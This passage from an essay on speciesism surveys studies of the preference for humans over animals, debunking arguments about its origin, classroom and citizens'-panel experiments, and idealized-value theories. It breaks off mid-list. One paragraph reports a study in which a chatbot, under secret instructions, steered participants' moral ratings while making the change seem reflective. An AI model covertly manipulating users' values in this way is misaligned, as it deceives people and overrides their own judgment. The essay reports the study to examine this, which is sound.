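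Thinking of humans as animals had no such effect. However, students who wrote that kind of essay didn't rate animals as any more similar to humans than the control group did, so they may never have felt that they shared a category with animals. The result is therefore weak evidence that a shared category isn't enough to make animals part of "us".

Bastian and colleagues also asked the Canadian students whether they would stand up for Muslims, immigrants and other minorities who were treated unfairly. Students who had likened animals to humans scored 83 out of 100, those who had likened humans to animals 71, and the control group 77. Only the difference between the first two groups was significant. Tribalism would lead us to expect an effect like this, because concern for one set of outsiders should spread to others. But Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024), in *Humanizing animals does not reduce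 blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, found no comparable benefit for people whom others liken to animals.

### How widely people share the preference

Most of these experiments used Americans, Europeans or university students. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the study of self-driving cars that Wilks and colleagues cited, provides the largest body of evidence from elsewhere. It collected 39.6 million decisions through a website with visitors from 233 countries and territories. Sparing humans over cats and dogs was among the three strongest preferences.

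Nearly 493,000 visitors also gave details such as their age, sex, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues divided these visitors into two groups by each characteristic, and every group preferred to spare humans. The strength of the preference varied more between countries, and was much weaker in a cluster made up of Latin America, France and some places with historical ties to France than elsewhere.

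This is good evidence that the preference is widespread among internet users, but it can't show that the preference is ancient. The visitors chose to take part, and nearly all of them must have lived in states whose laws protect humans far more than animals. Almost all of them can also read, although writing is only about five thousand years old. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola and colleagues call the priority of humans "a defining feature of most moral systems across time and cultures". The website's data can support the claim about cultures, but evidence about time would have to come from history, archaeology and people who have had little contact with modern states.

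### The three positions compared

The flexible view fits every result in the table below, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the view rules out so little. The other two views make predictions that could more easily prove false, and each fits poorly with a result that the other explains easily.

| Result | Coalitional view | Cultural view | Flexible view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people put humans before equally able chimpanzees | Predicts it | Fits, if people have learned a ranking | Fits |
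| Most people put humans before aliens | Predicts it | Has to assume that people extend the ranking to aliens | Fits |
| Monkeys do worse than equally able aliens | Doesn't explain it | Fits, since people are used to treating animals as inferior | Fits, if culture singles out animals |
| Many people would let aliens save their own kind first | Fits group loyalty | Fits, if people have learned a general norm of loyalty | Fits |
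| A foreign tourist does almost as well as a hometown stranger | Fits only if people treat all humans as one group | Fits a rule that every human counts | Fits |
| Concern declines gradually with evolutionary distance | Predicts a sharp drop after humans, which the survey could have missed | Fits, if people learn more about mammals | Fits |
| Likening animals to humans widens concern | Fits, though beliefs about animals' minds may explain it | Fits | Fits |

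## Does the origin of the preference discredit it?

Learning where a belief came from can be a good reason to give it up. Jaquet gives the example of Pam, who sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table and then remembers that she has eaten mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. Pam should stop believing in the kangaroo, since she could easily be seeing one even if the kitchen were empty. Jaquet argues that people who believe humans matter more than other animals are in a similar position, because tribalism could easily have led them to that belief even if it were false.

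### How a debunking argument works

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its two premises. The causal premise is that a certain process explains a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process doesn't track the truth, as when someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Anyone who learns that both are true of her belief is no longer justified in holding it.

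The causal premise is hard to satisfy, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no reason to doubt the theory of relativity. A causal process debunks a belief only if it fully explains the belief without any role for good reasons. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly argues that if people reached some of their moral beliefs by recognizing good reasons, an explanation that mentions only evolution and upbringing is incomplete, just as it would be for their beliefs about mathematics.

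Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false. There might really be a kangaroo in Pam's kitchen. Philosophers say that the mushrooms only undercut her belief, which means that they take away her reason for it without giving her a reason to believe the opposite. If she had a reliable burglar alarm and it hadn't gone off, that would rebut her belief, because it would be evidence that there was no kangaroo. Similarly, the origin of speciesism could deprive people of a reason to think that humans matter more, but it couldn't show that humans and animals matter equally.

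Losing that reason would still be serious, because some philosophers defend speciesism mainly by pointing out how certain they are of it. Jaquet compares them to G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he knew he had hands than of any premise in an argument against his knowing it. Moore therefore rejected such arguments without having to find the faulty premise. But someone whose certainty came from a pill could not rely on it, and Jaquet thinks tribalism and dissonance have affected people's certainty about speciesism in much the same way.

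### Jaquet's case against tribalism

The evidence that tribalism causes speciesism is mostly a resemblance between two sets of attitudes. Even if it does, Jaquet must show that tribalism is a poor guide to moral truth, not just that it is morally objectionable. The Nazis' experiments on prisoners were horrific, yet they arguably justified some beliefs about hypothermia.

One reason to distrust tribalism is that it evolved. It helped members of a tribe trust each other, and it would have been just as useful whether or not outsiders mattered less. If it has given people true moral beliefs, that is a matter of luck. The argument applies whether tribalism is an adaptation or a by-product. Kahane points out that a disposition which arose more randomly, for example through genetic drift, would be even less likely to track moral truth.

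The other reason is that tribalism has produced many false beliefs, above all the belief that people of other races matter less. It also distorts judgments of fact. In an experiment that Jaquet cites, résumés with white-sounding names got 50 percent more interview invitations than equally good résumés with Black-sounding names. Black and white basketball referees both called more fouls on players of the other race. Errors this frequent are a reason to distrust the judgments tribalism produces, even if we don't know why it causes them.

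The examples of résumés and fouls are less relevant than the racist moral beliefs, because someone can know exactly what a pig feels and still give its pain less weight. Tribalism may also have produced some true moral beliefs, such as that people should keep promises to strangers in their community and defend them from attack. Jaquet doubts that there are many of these, but nobody has counted them. A safer conclusion is that tribalism is a poor guide to how little outsiders matter. If people do see animals as outsiders, that is enough for Jaquet's argument, because a defender of speciesism would then need some independent reason to trust tribalism about animals, given how badly it misled people about foreigners.

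### Subtracting the unjustified part

Jaquet thinks that cognitive dissonance about eating meat also contributes to speciesist belief, and proposes a way to combine the two influences. It uses credences, which measure how confident someone is on a scale from 0 to 1. Let C1 be a person's credence that humans matter more, C2 the part that dissonance contributes and C3 the part that tribalism contributes. The credence she is entitled to is then at most

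C1 − (C2 + C3)

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.9 that humans matter more, of which dissonance contributes 0.2 and tribalism 0.3. Subtracting these leaves 0.4, which is below 0.5, so she should no longer believe it. If each process contributed only 0.15, she would be left with 0.6 and could still believe it, but less firmly. Jaquet thinks the true remainder is probably below 0.5. But nobody has measured these contributions, and the experiments on dissonance changed people's answers only slightly.

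Adding the two contributions is correct only if the processes work independently, and they may not. Dissonance gives meat-eaters a motive to believe that animals matter less, and tribalism might make this easier to believe by presenting animals as outsiders. If the woman's confidence depended on both, removing either one would reduce it from 0.9 to 0.4. Each would seem to contribute 0.5, and subtracting both would leave −0.1, which is not a possible credence. Jaquet suggests that people might not hold the belief if either influence were missing, and this problem can arise in such cases.

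The opposite problem arises if either process would be enough on its own. Removing one would then change nothing, so neither would seem to contribute.

| How the processes combine | Credence with both | Without dissonance | Without tribalism | Without either | Result of the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They work independently | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Each works only with the other | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
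| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In all three cases, the relevant figure is the 0.4 she would have if neither process had influenced her, but the subtraction gives 0.4 only in the first case.

The formula also wrongly treats a credence of 0 as neutral. If tribalism and dissonance explained all of the woman's confidence, she would be left with a credence of 0, making her certain that humans do *not* matter more. But undercutting a belief gives no reason to believe the opposite. Pam can go back to thinking that a kangaroo is very unlikely, because kangaroos hardly ever get into kitchens. Nobody has comparable statistics on how often one species matters more than another, so what the woman should believe depends on her other reasons.

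Jaquet argues that other moral intuitions supply those reasons. It seems wrong to treat peaceful, intelligent aliens the way people treat animals, and it seems that a merely biological feature, such as skin color, can't affect how much someone matters. If the speciesist intuition is unreliable, these intuitions may be enough to outweigh it. The intuition about aliens provides only limited support, though, because someone can think it wrong to farm aliens and still choose to help a human first. More than half of the participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiment would help a human before an alien from an equally intelligent species.

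### Whether impartial concern has a better history

Kahane warns that people who debunk an opponent's belief should first check where their own belief came from. The philosopher Joshua Greene suggests that people neglect distant children in need because our ancestors could never interact with anyone so far away. He finds the neglect hard to defend once we know this. But evolution also explains why people care about children nearby. People could become consistent by caring about both groups or neither, and the evolutionary explanation doesn't favor caring about both. Likewise, someone who learns that his concern for humans is an evolved loyalty could start caring more about pigs or less about people.

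*Famine, Affluence and Intuitions* (2018) raises a similar problem for Singer's use of such arguments. The intuition that you should save a child drowning in front of you is a good candidate for an evolved one, whereas the intuition that you needn't donate to famine relief abroad is too new to have evolved. If evolved intuitions are less reliable, we should trust the second intuition over the first, and so neither save the child nor donate.

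Singer had proposed a solution in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepted that altruism began with relatives and with partners who returned favors, but argued that reasoning then extended it to others. People who have to justify their conduct must offer reasons that others could accept, beyond their own benefit, and it is then hard to explain why those reasons should apply only within the tribe or the species. On this view, reason evolved because it helped people solve practical problems, but it can also lead them to truths that are useless for survival, as it does in mathematics.

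Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer applied this idea in a 2012 paper to the principle that equal amounts of well-being matter equally, whoever has them (the paper is discussed in Bramble 2017, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*). Believing this would have been a handicap for our ancestors, because it would have encouraged them to spend time and resources on strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think that reason explains the belief better than natural selection does.

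In 2011, Kahane answered an earlier version of Singer's argument with a story about a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard isn't special and that, if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. Doing so would be more consistent, but if counting the grass in his backyard was pointless, so is counting the rest. Reasoning can extend a concern in the same way, but this doesn't justify a concern that was unjustified to begin with.

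Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer that impartiality gives no guidance until we know what is good or bad for someone. The belief that pain is bad is about the easiest to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it should discredit this belief too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that the belief about pain survives careful reflection, but many people would say the same about their partiality to those close to them.

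Bramble suggests a better origin for the belief that pain is bad. Perhaps animals hated pain from the beginning because it really is bad, and selection then favored those that happened to feel it when injured. This would make the belief one of the best-founded that people have. But the suggestion is speculative, and it doesn't explain how a simple animal could have detected that pain was bad.

The dispute over pain doesn't help speciesists much, because they also think that pain is bad. They disagree with Singer about whether a pig's pain counts for less than a human's equal pain, and doubts about whether any pain matters would undermine both positions. Kahane's argument does help them in a limited way, since it shows that critics can't discredit their belief just by pointing out that it evolved.

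Jaquet replies to Kahane that the evidence that tribalism evolved is much stronger than the evidence for a separate, evolved moral sense. Moral thinking may be one use of a general ability to reason. The philosopher Michael Huemer compares this ability to eyesight, which evolved because it helped animals see things on Earth but also lets people see the stars. This plausibly explains how people learned that similar cases deserve similar treatment. But speciesists and their opponents disagree about whether a human's pain and a pig's equal pain are relevantly similar, and this principle doesn't resolve that disagreement.

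### Whether the rival intuitions are level

Shelly Kagan thinks that speciesists and their opponents both end up relying on intuition. In Hopster's account, Kagan imagines a speciesist who believes that human pain counts for more but can't support this with a further argument. Singer draws a line between beings that can feel and beings that can't, and Kagan doubts that anything except intuition supports that line either. If Singer may rely on intuition, the speciesist may too. Kagan denies that speciesism has to be a mere prejudice, though he doesn't wholeheartedly endorse it. He adds that racism relies on false factual claims, whereas this speciesist may have all her facts right.

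Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet interprets Kagan as arguing that this principle has counterexamples on one reading and assumes what Singer is trying to prove on the other.

Hopster still thinks the intuition behind equal consideration deserves more trust than the speciesist one. Equal consideration fits with fairness and non-discrimination, which people already value, while the speciesist's principle expresses favoritism, which they usually disapprove of. A racist could similarly say that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. Speciesist intuitions are also self-serving, since they benefit the people who have them whether or not the intuitions are true.

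The point about self-interest is useful because it doesn't depend on an uncertain evolutionary history. But it isn't decisive, since the belief that women should be able to vote also benefited the women who held it. Those women, however, could win over men who had nothing to gain. Speciesism has no equally disinterested judge, because everyone who can consider the question is human, although people who reject speciesism do so against their own interest.

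Hopster is more cautious about Jaquet's argument from dissonance, which succeeds only if eating meat is the *main* reason people are speciesists. In that argument, Jaquet also defined speciesism as the belief that there is a morally relevant difference between humans and other animals. Hopster objects that this definition would make even Singer a speciesist, since he thinks death is a greater loss to some beings than to others. Hopster concludes only that some speciesist intuitions are promising targets for debunking and that more research is needed.

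### Loyalty to family and loyalty to humans

Parents' partiality toward their children almost certainly evolved, yet few parents give it up when they learn about kin selection. If it is acceptable for them to keep putting their children first, it may also be acceptable for people to keep putting humans first.

Jaquet answers that partiality toward relatives comes from kin selection and partiality toward friends from reciprocity, so neither shows that tribalism is reliable. But kin selection doesn't track moral truth any better than tribalism does. Jaquet also suggests that people's beliefs about what they owe their families might be unjustified too. This is consistent, but many people would rather reject the debunking argument than accept that conclusion.

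Jaquet has a better answer, which doesn't mention evolution. People plausibly have special duties to their relatives because of their personal relationships, which would suffer if they treated relatives as strangers. Belonging to the same species is more like belonging to the same race. If a Dane and a Peruvian who have never met both began to give animals' suffering equal weight, they would be just as human as before. If this answer is right, the problem with loyalty to humans is that it has no relationship to protect, and its origin doesn't matter.

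Loyalty to family also has limits. A father may buy shoes for his own daughter and not for a stranger's, but he may not steal the other girl's shoes. Many people go beyond this limit when they put humans first. In Caviola and colleagues' last experiment, for example, some participants would harm a monkey to help a human.

The philosopher Bernard Williams didn't think loyalty to humans needed an impartial justification. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) explains and defends Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", which argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which some creatures matter more than others. Language and culture are not "being cheered on by the universe" any more than the remarkable abilities of insects are. In his view, humans simply matter more to us, and someone who values rationality or sentience instead is also starting from what humans happen to care about.

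Williams imagined aliens wiser than us who decide that the universe would be better without us. People who resisted them out of loyalty to humanity would be acting for a reason everyone understands, much like members of a culture who resist when another group tries to absorb it.

Debunking arguments don't undermine Williams's position, because he never claimed that loyalty reveals how much humans matter in themselves. Kahane mentions him as someone who has no reason to be impressed by such arguments. Williams's view is close to species-relativism, since aliens could presumably be just as loyal to their own kind.

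Hopster also objects that people can have an idea of loyalty to their species without it being good to act on that idea. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau discusses, argues that racists could likewise treat race as a reason that needs no further support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that racists have usually tried to justify themselves with claims about matters such as intelligence. That may be true, but a racist who stopped making such claims would be just as wrong.

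Grau finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing" and doesn't use Williams's argument to excuse how people treat animals. Grau claims only that being human is one of the things that can matter morally, and leaves open how much. Someone could accept this claim and discount animals' interests only slightly.

Setiya (2019), in *Humanism*, argues that people have reasons to care about human beings that they don't have to care about other animals, and that humans have rights against people that animals lack. These reasons apply equally to people born with severe cognitive disabilities, so they can't depend on intelligence. If being human is supposed to matter regardless of how humans feel about each other, a debunker can still ask how anyone came to know that it matters. If its importance depends on those feelings, this form of humanism is about as safe from debunking as Williams's.

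### Debunking a cultural origin

Debunking arguments can appeal to culture as well as evolution. Kahane quotes Singer's suggestion that people may hold their views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. A critic could offer a similar explanation for the belief that humans rank above animals. Herders profited from giving little weight to their cattle's interests, and preachers taught their congregations that God had given humans dominion over animals.

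Jaquet's argument from dissonance doesn't rely on evolution either. He compares the meat-eater to an environmentalist who drives an SUV and conveniently comes to believe that SUVs do little harm to the climate. The driver should distrust this belief because he would have wanted to hold it whatever the evidence.

One could also challenge opposition to speciesism by pointing to its origins. Kahane notes that Nietzsche would have seen Singer's utilitarianism as a residue of Judeo-Christian morality. A farmer might add that people feel sorry for pigs because they grew up in cities, reading picture books that portray pigs as human-like.

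Debunking therefore gives no reason to prefer either account of where speciesism came from. A cultural preference wouldn't be more trustworthy than an evolved one, or necessarily less so. Beliefs people learn from their culture can be well founded, as with most people's belief today that slavery is wrong. It depends on why people kept the belief. The history of the belief in human superiority would count in its favor if it lasted because its defenders had good answers to their critics, but against it if it lasted because it was convenient and animals couldn't object.

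People can also find good reasons for a belief that had a bad origin. Kahane mentions speculation that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, Marx could later have found good arguments for them. Speciesists could do the same, but they would have to make sure that their wish to keep the belief wasn't making the new arguments seem good.

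### If there are no moral truths

The arguments so far assume that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone feels. If there are no such truths, tribalism can't be criticized for failing to track them. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that people should stop believing in these independent truths, because if they existed, evolution would have left people with almost no moral knowledge. The philosopher Richard Joyce thinks that moral claims are attempts to state such truths and concludes that people are not justified in believing any of them, though he suggests they could keep morality as a useful fiction. Both responses apply to moral beliefs in general, not specifically to speciesism.

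If there are no independent moral truths, Jaquet's argument doesn't refute someone who says she cares more about humans but doesn't claim that they matter more in themselves. Impartiality also becomes harder to defend. As Kahane points out, if morality is built from human sentiments, it will presumably reflect the ones that lead most people to reject strict impartiality.

Origins could still matter in other ways. Whether cows feel pain is a question of fact, so a man who doubts it because he is about to eat beef has formed his opinion badly, whatever the status of morality. People also have feelings about their own preferences. A woman who learns that she discounts pigs' suffering mainly because she likes bacon may be ashamed and try to stop, but she may be glad of the preference if she learns that it comes from loyalty to other people.

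## What happens to the preference when people reflect

Researchers can't observe people reflecting under ideal conditions, but they can observe what ordinary reflection does. According to Hopster, if speciesist intuitions were quick and cursory, while opposition to speciesism emerged only after sustained thought, this would arguably raise doubts about speciesism. It would also suggest that the preference for humans might weaken under idealization. So far, the evidence doesn't fit this pattern well.

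### Emotion and deliberation

Caviola and Capraro told some Americans to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason, and told each group that many people believe its approach leads to good decisions. In the first experiment, 660 participants chose between saving a human and a highly intelligent chimpanzee, or between a dog and a pig. In the second, 508 participants divided $100 between two charities. In the third, 435 participants chose between a human or a dog and three other animals. On the 1-to-7 scales, 4 means the participant favored neither side.

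| Choice | Told to use emotion | Told to use reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human over chimpanzee, 1 to 7 | 5.97 | 6.42 |
| Dollars for humans, the rest for animals | 55.20 | 72.86 |
| Human over chimpanzee, elephant and pig, 1 to 7 | 5.70 | 6.17 |
| Dog over pig, 1 to 7 | 6.15 | 5.23 |
| Dollars for dogs, the rest for pigs | 74.36 | 63.31 |
| Dog over chimpanzee, elephant and pig, 1 to 7 | 5.16 | 4.29 |

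Telling people to use reason strengthened their preference for humans in all three experiments and weakened their preference for dogs. The preference for humans rose by about a third of a standard deviation in the dilemmas and two thirds in the donation experiment. Caviola and Capraro also ran a supplementary experiment that included people who received no instruction. Compared with them, people told to use reason favored humans more, and people told to use emotion favored humans less.

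In the donation experiment, participants liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans should matter more morally. Those told to use emotion mostly gave to the side they liked more, while those told to use reason mostly gave to the side they thought mattered more. The reason group was probably applying a ranking they already believed in, without asking whether it was justified. If the preference is mainly a gut loyalty, emotion should have strengthened it, so the result is some evidence against that version of the coalitional view. It fits a learned belief better, though tribalism in Jaquet's sense could also produce such a belief.

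Caviola and Capraro concede that participants may have given the answers they thought a rational or an emotional person would give. Excluding people who failed a check on whether they had followed the instruction, 145 of the 805 in the first experiment, could also have created some of the difference. People who say they think deliberatively favor humans more even when nobody has told them how to think, and the check removed self-described emotional thinkers from one group and self-described rational thinkers from the other.

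The choice between a human and a clever chimpanzee tests the species discount most directly, because their interests are more alike than those of a human and a typical animal. The donations are harder to interpret, since someone may give to a charity for humans because she thinks its beneficiaries need the money more.

A Polish experiment makes the American result less secure. In *The Impact of Emotional and Rational Thinking on Two Types of Speciesism* (2025), Broncel, Trojan and colleagues had people divide 100 zloty between charities for humans and charities for dogs, bears, fish or rats. As in the United States, people told to use reason showed less favoritism toward dogs over other animals than people told to use emotion. But the instructions made no overall difference to favoritism toward humans, whose charities received 61 zloty on average.

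This was a weak test, because the instruction to use reason hardly worked. Only 45 percent of those who received it said reason had guided them, compared with 42 percent of those given no instruction. Most participants were women, and nearly all had owned a pet, which may be why they gave slightly more to dogs than to humans. Still, neither experiment suggests that merely telling people to be rational makes them favor humans less.

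### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the others covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms.

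About a week later, 43 percent of these students agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charity. Singer and Cokelet had expected students to buy less meat as well, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change. The three researchers examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students and found that those who had studied the ethics of eating meat bought less meat afterward.

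The groups were not perfectly comparable. In the spring, students enrolled in paired groups without knowing the topics, which was close to random assignment, but enrollment in the fall was more haphazard. Vegetarian teaching assistants led all the discussions of meat. Students also received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Of those who used them, only 10 percent in each group chose something vegetarian or vegan. But two thirds of the students never used their vouchers, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

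*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) then repeated the study with 730 students. This time every group studied meat, about half of the students saw the film in class, and most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, although no comparison group answered the questionnaire. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students and compared them with 226 students from outside the courses.

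The table covers purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff that leaves out most small snacks.

| Group | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| First study, charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| First study, meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Replication, no class | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Replication, article and discussion | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Replication, article, discussion and film | 51.4% | 36.7% |

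The small drop among students who didn't see the film could be due to chance. But when the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat's share in this group fell from 30 to 25 percent, which was narrowly statistically significant. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions.

The students may have been responding to each other as much as to Rachels. After the first study, Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel thought social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while Singer and Cokelet thought reason might have played a bigger part. The replication partly supports both views. Meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian. But students agreed more with the case against meat if their assistant revealed being a vegetarian than if the assistant revealed eating meat.

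At the end of class, students could also pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Overall, 39 percent did, ranging from 5 to 79 percent across discussion groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced their intention to pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Students who pledged because a classmate did may not have been reflecting on the argument.

Moral arguments can also have the opposite effect. In the first study, the students assigned to study charity read an article by Singer against spending money on luxuries instead of giving it to people in poverty. Afterward, they were less inclined to say they would avoid expensive luxuries than the students who had studied meat. They may have resented the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up.

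### Opposing meat without ranking animals higher

Rachels's argument requires only modest concern for animals. Suppose a pig's suffering on a factory farm is 50 times as great as the pleasure people get from eating it. Then the pleasure doesn't justify the suffering for anyone who gives the pig's suffering more than a fiftieth of the weight of similar human suffering. A student who gives it a tenth of that weight should oppose factory farming, but would still relieve one human's pain before equal pain in each of nine pigs.

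She could also turn against factory farming without changing this fraction. She might have thought that pigs suffered too little to outweigh the pleasure of eating them, then changed her mind on learning how they live. Students answered questions about whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, whether they would avoid it and whether eating it should make them feel guilty, but they didn't have to weigh an animal's interest against a similar human one. The classroom studies therefore provide evidence about opposition to cruelty, but very little about the size of the species discount.

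The receipts are even less direct evidence, because people can apparently cut down on meat for reasons unrelated to how much animals matter. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar study at Occidental College, in which Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of these students' purchases, but gradually returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year, so such changes may not last.

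Opposition to cruelty and the preference for saving humans may also have partly different causes. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies with 472 people, who generally thought it worse to torture an animal than to kill it. For human victims, this difference was much smaller or reversed. Speciesism helped explain why people put more weight on human lives, but it mattered less for judgments about suffering once the researchers controlled for how much mind people attributed to each species.

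If Myers and colleagues are right, rescue dilemmas are a poor guide to how much people discount animals' pain, because the dilemmas are mostly about whose life to save. A class about suffering on farms might also barely change students' preference for saving human lives.

### Philosophers' opinions and dinners

Professional philosophers have had years to consider such arguments, yet they disagree about meat. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 48 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that eating meat and other animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances, while 26 percent favored vegetarianism and 18 percent veganism. A few chose more than one answer.

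On environmental ethics, 42 percent favored an anthropocentric view and 51 percent a non-anthropocentric one. But someone who thinks nature matters for its own sake can still value humans far more. Neither question measured how many philosophers would give a pig's pain the same weight as equal pain in a human.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013), an earlier survey by Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust, compared philosophers with other American professors. Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, as did 45 percent of other philosophers but only 19 percent of professors in other fields. The groups differed much less in what they ate, and those differences were not statistically significant. Thirty-seven percent of ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their previous evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers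 and 45 percent of professors in other fields.

Opinions did correlate with strict abstention. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, reported that 78 percent of the professors who never ate mammal meat thought eating it was bad, compared with 32 percent of those who sometimes ate it. But among those who ate it, opinions had little or no relationship to how much they ate. The Riverside students showed a similar pattern. In the replication, meat was in 20 percent of later purchases by students who considered factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 26 percent of those by other students.

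Philosophers may be failing to live up to their values, or they may care less about animals than their answers suggest. Someone who predicted idealized values from philosophers' stated opinions would expect reflection to change the preference for humans more than someone who relied on what philosophers eat.

Reflection may not have produced philosophers' opinions about animals. People already inclined to question common practices may be more likely to become philosophers, and those troubled by the treatment of animals may be more likely to specialize in ethics. To find out whether reflection changed their views, researchers would have to ask students about animals before they chose philosophy and again years later, and do the same with similar students who chose other subjects.

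### Citizens' panels and guided persuasion

Citizens' assemblies avoid some of this self-selection by bringing together people from different backgrounds. In 2025, the British animal charity RSPCA commissioned one with 44 members (RSPCA, *The people of the UK have spoken*). They made 16 recommendations, including a service that would call on the public to help restore local wildlife habitats (Farming News, *RSPCA*). The charity said that many members' views had changed and that some had begun to eat fewer animal products (RSPCA, *citizens assembly urges uk government to act on animal welfare pledges*). But the RSPCA campaigns for animals, and it asked the assembly how to improve animals' future, not whether humans should come first.

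A broad majority of the parties in Denmark's parliament agreed to set up a panel of 36 ordinary citizens, run by an independent secretariat. The members met over two full weekends and three online evenings, according to EPTA's *Citizen's panel on animal welfare*. Agrodigital's *36 daneses al azar podrían decidir el futuro del sector porcino* (2026) reports that they proposed cutting pig production drastically unless welfare improves.

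The proposal would put pigs' welfare ahead of some farmers' income and some consumers' preferences. Someone could support it and still apply a large species discount, because those human interests are much less serious than the pigs' interest in avoiding prolonged suffering.

Role reversal tests the ranking more directly. In *We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans*, researchers asked professionals in animal research to imagine superior aliens experimenting on people under the "3R" principles that guide animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce their number and refine procedures to lessen their suffering. Although the participants knew the subject well, they didn't converge after thinking about the same case. Some accepted the experiments with mixed feelings, others rejected them outright, sometimes on gut feeling, and others wanted ethics to go beyond the 3R principles.

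When people do change their minds in a discussion, they may have been steered, even if the discussion felt like reflection. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot discussed an immoral act with each participant, under secret instructions to raise the participant's rating of the act if it was low and lower it if it was high. The chatbot was supposed to do this politely, with evidence and questions, so that the new rating would seem more reflective.

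A citizens' panel could provide better evidence if its organizers measured the species discount itself. They could ask members, before the first meeting and again a year after the last, how many pigs would matter as much as one human if each were in the same amount of pain. They could also run several panels, some led by people who defend putting humans first and others by people who reject it. If the panels' answers moved closer together regardless of who led them, that would be much better evidence of what reflection does than a change in one panel.

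## How idealized values are defined and where animals enter

Philosophers who appeal to idealized values imagine a much better process of reflection than a classroom or a citizens' panel can offer. They disagree about what the process should include and whose values should go into it, and both choices affect animals.

### Full information

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it would fade. In this process, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and reasons about them without mistakes. Nobody praises or shames her, or tells her what she ought to want. Sennett writes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt wanted this idea to replace talk of the good and the right, but that his account is unworkable as it stands.

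New facts could make someone care more about animals without changing her species discount, as may have happened with the students who learned about factory farms. If a woman gives a pig's suffering a tenth of the weight she gives equal human suffering, and learns that a pig in a crate suffers five times as much as she thought, her concern for the pig grows fivefold but the weight is still a tenth.

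Picturing a pig's pain in detail might reduce the discount itself. People in Caviola and Capraro's American experiments favored humans less when told to rely on emotion, and vividness could have a similar effect. But Brandt's test might remove too much. A liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother are also learned, and might also weaken if a person kept reminding himself how he came by them. If loyalty to humans faded along with everything else, that would be little reason to reject it in particular.

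The effect of learning facts also depends on what a person already cares about. Brandt expected people who had been through the therapy to choose a utilitarian society, but *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that they would choose it mainly because they were benevolent to begin with. Similarly, someone who cares nothing for pigs could learn everything about their pain and still not care.

In Peter Railton's version, what is good for someone is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and made no errors. A dehydrated traveler may crave milk, for example, but his informed self would want him to want water. For moral rightness, Railton adds that the interests of everyone affected should count equally. If "everyone" includes pigs, this rules out by definition giving their interests less weight because of their species. If it includes only humans, pigs' interests count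 only as far as the humans happen to want them to.

### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method relies mainly on consistency. A person starts with her considered judgments, leaving out any she made when upset, frightened, unsure or likely to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would explain the rest. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until her principles and judgments are consistent. In the wide version, she also considers rival theories and the arguments for them.

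Someone might believe all of the following:

- We should save a severely disabled human before an equally able chimpanzee.
- Only the difference in species could justify this.
- A difference in species can't justify anything by itself.

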